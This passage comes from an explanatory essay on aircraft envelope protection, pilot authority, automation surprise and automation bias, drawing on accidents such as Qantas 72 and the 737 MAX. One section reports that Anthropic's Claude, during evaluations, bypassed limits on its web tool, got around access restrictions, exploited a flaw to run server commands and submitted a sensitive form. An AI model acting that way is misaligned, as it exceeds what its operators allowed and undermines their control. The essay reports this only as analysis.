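When the A330 that was pulled up gradually got back to its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was already 172 feet higher. A fast pull also helped the 777 at this speed, but with flaps and gear down it lost 67 feet in a fast pull and 50 feet in a slower one. In that fast pull, the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees, and the 777 gained 900 feet before it stopped climbing, at 105 knots and full thrust.

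The committee found no distinct advantage in the 777's soft limits, and the committee's pilots got more consistent results in the A330. The pilots still preferred soft limits, a preference they called subjective, because designers might not foresee a situation in which a pilot needed the aircraft's full capability.

These tests favour Airbus's design for a common kind of emergency, but they were small. The pilots knew when each manoeuvre was coming, and two of them had been military test pilots or instructors. None was startled, so the tests provide little direct evidence about startled pilots, whom hard limits should help most. The two aircraft also flew at different speeds and weights. No run reached 2.5 g, so the committee never tested the extra performance it wanted pilots to have.

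Before the tests, none of the US airlines flying these Airbus types taught the full pull that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. They still taught the gradual technique from older aircraft, and so gave up much of the benefit of the protections. United Airlines changed its procedure as a result.

Airbus says newer airliners with envelope protection have reduced accidents caused by loss of control in flight by 89%. These aircraft also have better displays, engines and warning systems than the ones they replaced, which may explain part of the reduction. Airbus's examples of aircraft with envelope protection include the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figure supports envelope protection in general but doesn't show that hard limits work better than soft ones.

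### The case for soft limits

Rogers argued that a designer who prevents pilot error may replace it with design error. He cited an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's logic kept the reversers and ground spoilers locked until it sensed weight on both main wheels. Landing in bad weather on a wet runway, the A320 skimmed over the water and didn't press hard enough on its wheels to unlock these devices. By the time the crew could use them, too little runway remained to stop.

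The lockout guards against a serious hazard. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, killing everyone on board. But at Warsaw the aircraft was already on the runway, so the lockout prevented nothing and took away the crew's best means of stopping. Airbus later changed the logic so that the speed brakes extend slightly when there is weight on one wheel, which helps press the aircraft down. It did not add a manual override, although Polish investigators had recommended studying one.

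Engine thrust supports Rogers's argument even more strongly, because some thrust limits served only to save money. One airline had capped its A319 engines at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. Operators did this to save fuel and make engines last longer. Those are good reasons on a normal day, but a crew caught in a sudden downdraft after take-off could not get the remaining thrust. In an A320 simulator, pilots flew through two such encounters with engine models that differed in thrust by about 10%. With the more powerful engine, they lost 395 feet instead of 495 in one encounter and 120 instead of 185 in the other. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 had a soft limit for this situation, which let pilots get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar.

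A designer who turns a conventional limit into a hard one gives the pilot no way to act on the difference between convention and danger. The 2.5 g limit is harder to judge, since it is protective and breaching it can itself cause an accident. How much a pilot would gain depends mostly on how steep the dive is. If speed stays constant and the load builds up at once, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out is

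height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the load as a multiple of normal gravity, and γ is the angle of the dive. At 390 knots in a 30-degree dive, a 2.5 g pull costs about 1,150 feet and a 3.5 g pull about 700. The extra load saves 450 feet, which could easily decide whether the aircraft hits the ground. In a descent as shallow as those in the committee's tests, it would save less than three feet. Pulling the A330's stick fully back instead of gradually saved 28. So hard limits suit the far more common case of an aircraft flying gently towards a hill, while the extra load matters in a steep dive.

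Rogers proposed keeping Airbus's limits and adding a button on the stick. One press would raise the load limit to 3 g and a second to 3.5 g. The structure must withstand 3.75 g, and he calculated that a lighter aircraft might withstand more. An A320 that must withstand 3.75 g at 169,750 pounds would carry the same total load at 4.9 g once it had burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds. But Rogers admitted that Airbus had no engineering analysis to support the higher figure. A likely problem is that some parts, such as the engines, don't get lighter as fuel burns. At 4.9 g, an engine's mountings would have to carry nearly five times its weight.

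John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, objected that the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one. He also told Aviation Today that airlines would have to train pilots to use the button and had no data on which to base the training. Both objections are reasonable, because the button helps only a pilot who can tell, while diving at the ground, that 2.5 g is too little and that the wing can produce more lift without stalling.

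### What one survival can prove

Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. On February 19, 1985, a Boeing 747SP was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered with increasing left aileron until it could add no more. Once the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled right, dropped its nose and fell to about 9,000 feet in roughly two minutes.

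During the recovery, the load passed 5 g. According to Aviation Today, the aircraft lost one whole elevator, three quarters of the other and more than 30 feet of its horizontal stabiliser, and its wings and landing gear were damaged. The crew still regained control and landed in San Francisco.

The 747SP had conventional controls, so no computer limited how hard the crew could pull. The flight proves that an airliner can survive more than 3.75 g at least once. By then the aircraft had crossed most of an ocean and burned much of its fuel, so 5 g was less severe than it would have been at take-off weight. The flight is weaker evidence that the crew needed 5 g. They regained control with 9,000 feet left, and a gentler pull would have used more of that height, but the aircraft might still have recovered before reaching the sea. If slightly more of the tail had come off, the same flight would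 be an argument for hard limits.

Lauber answered that an Airbus would not have entered the dive. As the speed fell, the low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and traded height for speed. That is plausible, but nobody tested it on that flight either, and Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

There is also no good way to count the cases on each side. Investigators may write a report about the damage when a pilot pulls 3 g and survives, but few people hear of a flight that lands normally because a hard limit kept a startled pilot from stalling. Pilots can also destroy a sound aircraft when the controls physically allow it, as on Flight 587, where the first officer broke off the tail fin with the rudder.

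### When the protection itself is wrong

A hard limit protects an aircraft only if the measurements behind it are correct. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian report, describes how one of the three units that supply air data and position began sending out false spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. Lowering the nose is correct when the wing is about to stall, which is what a very high angle of attack normally means, but this wing was flying normally. The dive injured 119 of the 315 people on board, according to FlightGlobal.

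The aircraft had three units to protect it from a fault in any one of them. The ATSB (2011) found that the algorithm for processing angle of attack did not handle one very specific situation, in which several spikes from a single unit could produce a nose-down command. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to fix this. The investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. They did not establish what had set off the false data.

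That record makes this fault extremely rare, but false readings can reach the protections in other ways. In 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The crew held the stick back to stop the descent and eventually switched off an air data unit, which put the aircraft into alternate law. The European regulator then ordered an emergency procedure based on switching off two of the three units. Airbus pilots can therefore disable a protection that is acting on false readings, but only indirectly and after diagnosing the problem. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX also pushed the nose down on false angle-of-attack readings, as the next section describes.

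A more recent event looks similar but supports a narrower conclusion. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a copy of the US investigators' account, records that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and that there were 22 minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as one elevator and aileron computer took over from another.

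Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines that solar flares could disturb these computers when they ran one new software version. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US-registered aircraft might need a fix. Regulators required the fix before the next passenger flight.

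The explanation is still provisional. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft designers usually guard against this by running the same calculation on several channels and using the majority result. Daniels, who has written software for Airbus landing gear, suspects that the new version added a function that the other channels did not check, but he calls this a guess. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, lists the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, and the US investigation remains open.

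Investigators have not officially found that an envelope protection misfired on the JetBlue flight, so the case differs from Qantas 72. But it does show that the computers that enforce the structural limit might also be able to make the aircraft exceed it. An override button would probably not have helped. The event ended within five seconds and the autopilot corrected it, so a pilot who had quickly switched off the automation might have made things worse.

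### Limits that no reasoning can unlock

Drone designers have also begun to face the question of who has the final say, because the software on some drones can now generate its own reasons for crossing a boundary. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue system that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to interpret clues and propose changes of plan. If a drone finds a red hat in a lake, for example, the software may propose moving the search to the water.

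If a plan would break a regulation, such as by entering prohibited airspace, separate software agents assess the legal, ethical and safety concerns, and a human operator can approve or reject the plan. Autonomous behaviour may never cross certain other limits, whatever rationale the language model generates. These include a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, geofences (boundaries drawn on a map) and a battery reserve.

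The limits are absolute because language models can produce fluent arguments for a wrong conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, the drones are looking for a cyclist who was riding a red bike, and the camera shows a blue one. When asked twice whether the blue bike was relevant, the model gave one no and one yes, each with a plausible explanation. If a good enough explanation could let a drone fly below the minimum altitude, a single wrong but well-argued answer could override the limit.

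Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the system in simulation, with seven profiles of lost people and 20 clues, and it generally adapted its searches as they expected. They did not report trying to persuade the software to exceed its envelope, so the absolute limits are a design principle with good reasons behind it but little test evidence so far. Whoever sets the limits also faces a difficult choice about which ones should be absolute. A geofence around an airport and a rule against entering its airspace may cover the same area, but the operator can waive only the rule. A battery reserve protects the drone, but a rescuer might willingly lose the drone to keep a drowning child in view. eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives remote pilots of small drones nearly the same permission to break rules as 14 CFR 91.3 gives other pilots. If the reserve bound the operator as well as the software, the operator,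 like the A320 pilot, would have permission to exceed the limit but no way to do it.

Pilots' unions want airline crews to keep authority over automated systems. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), a position paper from the international federation of pilots' associations, holds that pilots should be able to disengage any malfunctioning system completely and regain manual control, simply and without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. If a system reconfigures itself, pilots should be able to undo the change at once when it is wrong or when they judge that safety requires it. A joint paper by IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, which African Pilot (2026) covered in January, holds that artificial intelligence may support the crew but that people must keep command and make the final decisions.

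IFALPA's demand would have been useful on the Lufthansa flight, where the crew had time to work out what was wrong. It is less convincing when an event lasts five seconds, or when a startled pilot mistakes a working protection for a broken one. IFALPA offers no data on how often pilots would make that mistake.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues want limits that a drone's automation cannot override on its own reasoning, while IFALPA wants people to be able to switch automated systems off. These positions are compatible. A designer could satisfy both by letting a human override a limit that the software cannot. The software could then request to exceed the limit but could not approve its own request.

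### Responsibility stays behind

A person who formally has final authority may still be unable to use it. At an aerospace conference in 2026, Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued that pilots can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Aerospace America (2026) reports that she based this on 14 CFR 91.3, under which the pilot in command remains legally responsible however much of the flying is automated.

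Pritchett complains that designers let automation act freely and then expect people to notice when it goes wrong. People are poor at watching for rare failures, as a US National Research Council report found in 1951. Pilots' flying skills also fade with disuse. A pilot may therefore have permission to intervene, working controls and full responsibility, but notice the problem too late to act.

This doesn't mean pilots should hand over more control. Pritchett said that there is a technical malfunction on about 20% of normal airline flights, and that crews usually handle it without anyone outside the cockpit hearing about it. Counting only accidents therefore misses most of the pilots' successes.

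Her remedy is automation that shows the crew what it is doing and why, and prompts them for help before it reaches its limits. She said most current systems cannot do this. A request to exceed a limit can serve the same purpose if it reaches the pilot early enough, because the pilot, who will be responsible for the decision, can then make it before the aircraft crosses the limit. A pilot who has two seconds and no explanation will be just as responsible but can do little more than guess.

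## Informed consent and automation surprise: does the operator understand the request?

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a 1999 simulator study in which air traffic control sent pilots an impossible clearance by text message, such as an instruction to descend to 12,000 feet when the aircraft was already descending through 11,000. Pilots whose software automatically loaded a clearance into the autopilot once they accepted it were less likely to notice the contradiction. When the aircraft began the climb they had just approved, they reacted late or in the wrong way, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed was broken.

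Requiring a pilot's approval looks like an obvious safeguard against a bad request to exceed a limit. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The machine stops at the limit and waits for approval.
2. The operator can see what the machine proposes to do.
3. The operator can tell a bad proposal from a good one.
4. The operator has time to refuse before the action takes effect.

If all four premises are true, the aircraft exceeds a limit only when someone has knowingly allowed it. A bad request can get through despite human approval if any one of them is false. If each premise held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66% of the time. In a real cockpit, the failures tend to occur together, because a rushed pilot has less time to refuse and also reads the display less carefully.

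### Consent and exception

In the NASA study *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) distinguished two ways for pilots and machines to share decisions. Under management by consent, the machine pursues goals that people have set but needs a pilot's approval before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, it does everything the flight requires unless a pilot objects.

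The difference matters most when the pilot does nothing. If a distracted pilot ignores a proposed descent that would break the speed limit, a system that works by consent doesn't fly it, while one that works by exception does.

The two arrangements are adjacent levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Dekker and Woods reprint in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the machine carries it out. At level seven, the machine acts and then informs the human.

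The first example of management by consent that Billings knew of was on the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot acted. Billings liked the idea because it keeps pilots involved and lets them stop an inappropriate action. But he insisted that consent be informed, and said researchers still had to learn how to keep approval from becoming perfunctory. He also expected pilots to resent and find ways around any task that existed only to check that they were still there. Operators who must approve many harmless steps may therefore become careless about later requests.

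Olson and the human factors researcher Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots also strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Management by exception is sensible for an unimportant task but riskier under time pressure, because a pilot who is too busy to approve a proposal is probably also too busy to catch a bad one.

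Some evidence suggests that consent also helps people perform better. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on identifying targets in drone images, participants did better and felt less stress when they approved the software's choices or could veto them than when the software gave them less help. Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent, and one participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing". But the result doesn't show that people caught the software's mistakes, and the task had no operating limit to exceed.

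### Whether the machine stops

A conventional flight computer waits for approval only where its designers programmed it to, and they may have chosen the wrong place. In Olson's example, the Boeing 757's flight management computer deleted the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot entered a new landing runway. The designers had assumed that a new runway usually meant landing in the opposite direction, which would require a new descent path.

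A controller sometimes moves an aircraft only to the adjacent parallel runway and still expects the crew to meet the old restrictions. The pilot enters the new runway, checks that it is the right one and approves the change. Pilots quite often fail to notice that the change has removed the restrictions, and the aircraft then misses an assigned altitude. The computer waited for approval, but the pilot thought they were approving only the new runway.

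Software that works out its own way of completing a task may not stop at a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour by the company's AI model, Claude, on real websites during tests and everyday work. Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

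Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, a remedy that doesn't rely on the model stopping to ask. Ordinary autopilots don't improvise like this, so the finding is relevant to aircraft mainly where designers let language models plan flights, as in the search-and-rescue drones described earlier.

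### What pilots approve without noticing

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined whether pilots could give informed consent when the machine waited for their consent before acting. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different hidden conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or step in. The researchers varied the kind of conflict, the time pressure and the design of the display.

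An earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), defines the conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or is impossible, like a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an undesirable way.

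Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

The runway change shows why extra actions are hard to catch. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the displays that should confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all their instruments. A pilot who looks for the new runway and doesn't find it knows something is wrong. But if the automation changes the runway and also deletes the altitude restrictions, the pilot sees the correct runway and has no reason to look further.

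This experiment comes closer than most to testing a request to exceed a limit, because some of its conflicts involved a clearance that clashed with an existing constraint or regulation, and the pilot could refuse it. Such tests are uncommon. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on making automation easier to understand, found that participants responded to a machine's proposals in only six studies, or 35% of the total. In one of those, participants had to find where a drone mission plan violated constraints they had been given.

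Olson and Sarter's clearances also came with a controller's authority, which a proposal from planning software would lack. That authority seems to have made pilots less critical. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The second finding is harder to explain. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system also understand it less well, and so know less about what to check.

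Pilots sometimes missed information even when it was on the screen. Olson writes that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight management computer still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The computer can also show only a small part of its data at once, so a pilot has to realise that a figure is worth checking and remember which page it is on.

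Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely to notice the automation behaving inappropriately than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson's explanation is that they had forgotten some of their initial training but hadn't yet seen enough in service to make up for it.

Automation can also free up pilots' attention. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) had already tested whether pilots noticed unacceptable clearances sent as digital messages. Olson cites related work by the same researchers as evidence that automation may help pilots keep track of the overall route and its hazards. That wider view might well help a pilot notice that a proposed route runs into a storm, but it would be less help in noticing a deleted altitude restriction.

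### Time to refuse

The crew of the American Airlines 757 that hit a mountain near Cali in 1995 had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and were short of time. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, so they entered "R" in the flight management computer. The computer matched that letter to a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. It had no way to detect that a turn away from the destination made no sense, so the aircraft turned. According to Olson, the crew needed almost a minute to realise they were heading nearly the opposite way, while descending among mountains.

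People who are short of time tend to use less information, or use it more superficially, and to stick with one strategy. Refusing a proposal may also take longer than approving it, because approval can take one button press while refusal may mean working out an alternative and typing it in. Olson cites a survey in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control.

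Pilots can switch to a simpler autopilot mode instead of typing new instructions into the flight management system. Billings noted that this is often easier but may remove some of the protection that full automation provides.

Under management by exception, the operator must decide when to interrupt but need not approve every step. Dekker and Woods studied that decision by asking four air traffic controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot to handle an incident in a possible future system. In that system, crews would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary.

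In the incident, an aircraft's radio failed near two crossing streams of traffic. The crew had just reported starting a climb, and the aircraft had also stopped transmitting its altitude. Nobody could tell where it would level off, or whether it would continue to its home base or land somewhere closer.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately and keep them five miles apart, but another objected that this would be "a mad scramble". The group then considered having every crew announce its manoeuvres in advance, but thought the controller would get too many messages to handle. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft could have made matters worse, since the ones behind would still have been choosing their own paths. A general warning to other crews would have helped little because the controllers didn't know where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually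 one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods described a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that the disruption is necessary, but one who waits for clear evidence may have too little time left to act on it. An alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because it will usually sound too early or too late. The right timing is also hard to learn from experience, because when a controller separates two aircraft early, nobody finds out whether they would have come close.

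Six people discussing drawings of a radar screen, with no hard time limit, couldn't agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how much freedom to take from them. Controllers with traffic moving towards them would presumably find these decisions harder, but this exercise can't show how often they would fail.

Dekker and Woods recommended that automation keep its supervisor informed of how much effort it needs to stay on target. This would give a crew the kind of early warning Pritchett called for.

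### Surprise, startle and mode error

An automation surprise happens when the automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Of the pilots who answered the survey for *Automation management strategies*, 78.2% had experienced one.

Startle is a physical reflex to something sudden and intense. A loud bang can make a pilot flinch, even if the pilot knows at once what caused it. An aircraft that quietly fails to begin its descent may surprise the crew without startling them. Startle and surprise can also happen together, as when a false stall warning goes off just after take-off.

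A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of the automation but is wrong in the active mode. In January 1992, the crew of an A320 approaching Strasbourg apparently meant to select a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 people. The crew don't seem to have noticed how steeply they were descending, so they never had the surprise that might have alerted them to the mode error.

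In 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the autopilot makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept pushing the nose down to land while the autopilot trimmed it up. They noticed that something was wrong but never worked out why the aircraft was so hard to control. It pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

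Sarter and David Woods did much of the early research on automation surprises. In their 1992 survey, most pilots said the automation had surprised them. They then studied the A320, whose systems acted more independently than those of earlier airliners. They first collected pilots' accounts, then ran a full-mission simulation and published the results in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred in the simulation, and pilots had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all. Automation had reduced pilots' wrong control inputs, but pilots more often failed to act when they should have.

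Part of the reason is where pilots look. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic instruments such as the airspeed indicator much more than the displays showing what the automation was doing. They often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes saw the name of a mode without understanding what it would make the aircraft do.

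Pilots struggle to explain automation surprises even when they have time to think. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave questionnaires to 202 airline pilots and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot read descriptions of three events, from a set of five, in which the automation had worked as designed but surprised the crew. Pilots could give as many explanations as they liked for each event.

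| What the aircraft did | Every explanation adequate | No explanation adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% | 9% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| Did not make a turn selected just after take-off | 48% | 32% |
| Kept its old heading after a runway change | 29% | 58% |
| Missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

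Most pilots could explain the overshoot because they would face the same difficulty when flying by hand. The last two events depended on data and calculations inside the flight management computer, which pilots can't easily see. Rank, flight hours and the source of a pilot's automation training made no detectable difference, although the captains averaged nearly 11,000 hours.

Of these events, the unwanted climb is the closest to a limit problem, because the aircraft failed to level off at its assigned altitude. The autopilot had entered a mode for capturing the first altitude and no longer responded to the new one. Only about half the pilots consistently gave adequate explanations of the events while sitting at a desk. They might do better with their own automation, since some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they normally flew, but they would have far less time in the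 air.

### Why a surprising request is ambiguous

A surprising request from the automation may be based on information the pilot lacks, such as the position of an aircraft hidden in cloud, or it may be wrong. A sensor may have failed, or the software may have calculated correctly but without an important fact, such as where the other traffic is.

When an airliner suddenly pitches down, the pilot may be unable to tell whether its computers are preventing a stall or responding to false readings, as on Qantas Flight 72. The pilot's surprise shows only that their understanding doesn't match the data or assumptions behind the computers' action. A pilot who always refuses to trust the computers will sometimes reject a warning that would have saved the flight, but always trusting them risks automation bias, which the next section covers.

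A request is easier to judge when it comes with a reason. Olson complained that automated systems usually display a lot about what they are doing but little about why. A pilot told only to climb has nothing to check. If the display adds that there is traffic 500 feet below, the pilot can confirm this on the traffic display or by looking out of the window.

The check is useful only if it relies on different information from the request. If one faulty sensor produces both the request and the reason for it, the two will be consistent but wrong.

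### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to compensate. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The original version relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

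On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, as it does before a stall. The crew also received alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

The captain countered each movement with the trim switches on the control column. This stopped MCAS for about five seconds, and then it started again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

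Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew could not have considered it as an explanation. The single bad sensor also produced several symptoms that pointed to different problems. The shaking column suggested a stall, the disagreeing instruments suggested unreliable airspeed, and the moving stabiliser suggested a trim fault. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed more directly to the cause, but a software error kept it from working on this aircraft.

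MCAS acted without requesting approval, and the crew were not deciding whether to waive a limit. In practice, the system worked by exception, which left the pilots to oppose a function they didn't know existed.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and respond with an existing emergency procedure, whatever the cause. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move. Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading that would set off MCAS, so the test pilots did not also face the shaking control column and the other alerts.

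The assumption had some basis. A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, used two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser trim, and flew on to Jakarta. They did this without diagnosing the faulty sensor or having heard of MCAS. An operator can therefore sometimes be right to refuse an action without understanding what caused it.

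Telling pilots about the function was not enough either. Boeing had described MCAS to airlines by the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019. A false sensor reading triggered MCAS again, and the crew used the cut-out switches. But they could not move the stabiliser back by hand, because it was already well out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast. They apparently restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

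In November 2020, the FAA approved a redesigned MCAS that compares readings from both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also added MCAS to the manuals and training, but surviving a false reading no longer depends on the crew identifying it within seconds.

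## Deference: accepting too readily and refusing too readily

Three captains on different flights each have a seriously ill passenger on board. In each cockpit, planning software recommends the nearest airport, where the crosswind is 32 knots and the airline's limit is 30. All three captains accept.

Captain Ali accepts because the software recommended the airport, and would have accepted even if the software had used yesterday's wind report. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it adequately, or to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them.

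Captain Berg has used the software for a year without catching an error and no longer looks at the weather page. A warning of stronger gusts arrived ten minutes ago, and Berg hasn't seen it. This is complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it has always worked.

Captain Costa reads the latest wind report, confirms that the runway is wide and dry, and decides that a quick landing is worth exceeding the limit by two knots. Costa's reliance on the advice is justified because Costa has good evidence that it is sound.

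A fourth captain, Dunn, gets the same recommendation and refuses it. Dunn has ignored the software since it recommended a closed runway last month. If the nearest airport is the right choice, this refusal is disuse, which means rejecting automation that would have helped.

If the wind stays steady, Ali, Berg and Costa will all land safely, and their flight data will look the same. But if the advice had been bad because of an old wind report or a wet runway, Costa would have noticed and refused it, while Ali and Berg would have carried on. Asking whether an operator would have refused bad advice is a fair test only for errors the operator could reasonably detect. The test also doesn't require a new check every time. A pilot with no time to check can be justified in following a warning that has an excellent record, as the next section explains.

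In the NASA review *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) treat complacency as flawed monitoring and automation bias as flawed decision-making. They divide the resulting errors into omission, when an operator misses a problem the machine didn't flag, and commission, when an operator follows bad advice. A pilot who wrongly grants a request to exceed a limit makes an error of commission.

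Some researchers have argued that people should check a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Mosier and colleagues object that airliner automation is so reliable that pilots would hardly monitor it under this rule. The consequences of an error also matter. A pilot may reasonably skip a check on a fuel-saving tip but make the same check before landing beyond a crosswind limit.

### False fires and a flawed route

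Researchers can test how readily people accept bad advice by giving it to them on purpose and counting how many follow it. In the 1990s, when the idea of automation bias was new, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator in which some of the automated information was wrong. In one event, described in *Automation Bias*, the engine display showed a fire warning that no other cockpit indicator supported, and every pilot shut down the engine even though it was working normally.

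A pilot might reasonably choose to accept some unnecessary engine shutdowns, because an airliner can fly on one engine and an engine fire can destroy the aircraft. But many of these pilots don't seem to have weighed the risks that way. When explaining their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember other signs of fire that had never appeared, which the researchers called "phantom memory". The pilots' acceptance also fails the test, because a group that always shuts down the engine on a false alert can't do so more often on a true one.

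Adding a second pilot did not solve the problem. Phantom memories of other signs of a fire occurred again in a 2001 experiment with two-person crews, although two crews left the engine running and correctly reported that there had been no other signs.

In the original experiment, the researchers also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But when Mosier and colleagues analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This could mean that feeling accountable makes pilots more careful, or that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

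Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). When the aid failed, those students responded correctly much less often than the students who had only the flight instruments. The students were not pilots and risked nothing by being wrong, but the comparison shows that people can do worse with an unreliable aid than with none.

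Pilots can defer to a proposed route in much the same way. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots with different designs of a route-planning tool to study "brittleness", the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. When the computer suggested a route early on, pilots tended to favour it, even when the computer's incomplete model of the situation had produced a poor plan.

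The timing matters because an early suggestion changes the question the pilot is trying to answer. Without one, the pilot must decide where the aircraft should go, and will probably look at the weather, the fuel and several routes. Once a route is on the screen, it is easier to ask only whether anything is wrong with it. The pilot may then miss a problem that involves something the computer left out of its calculation.

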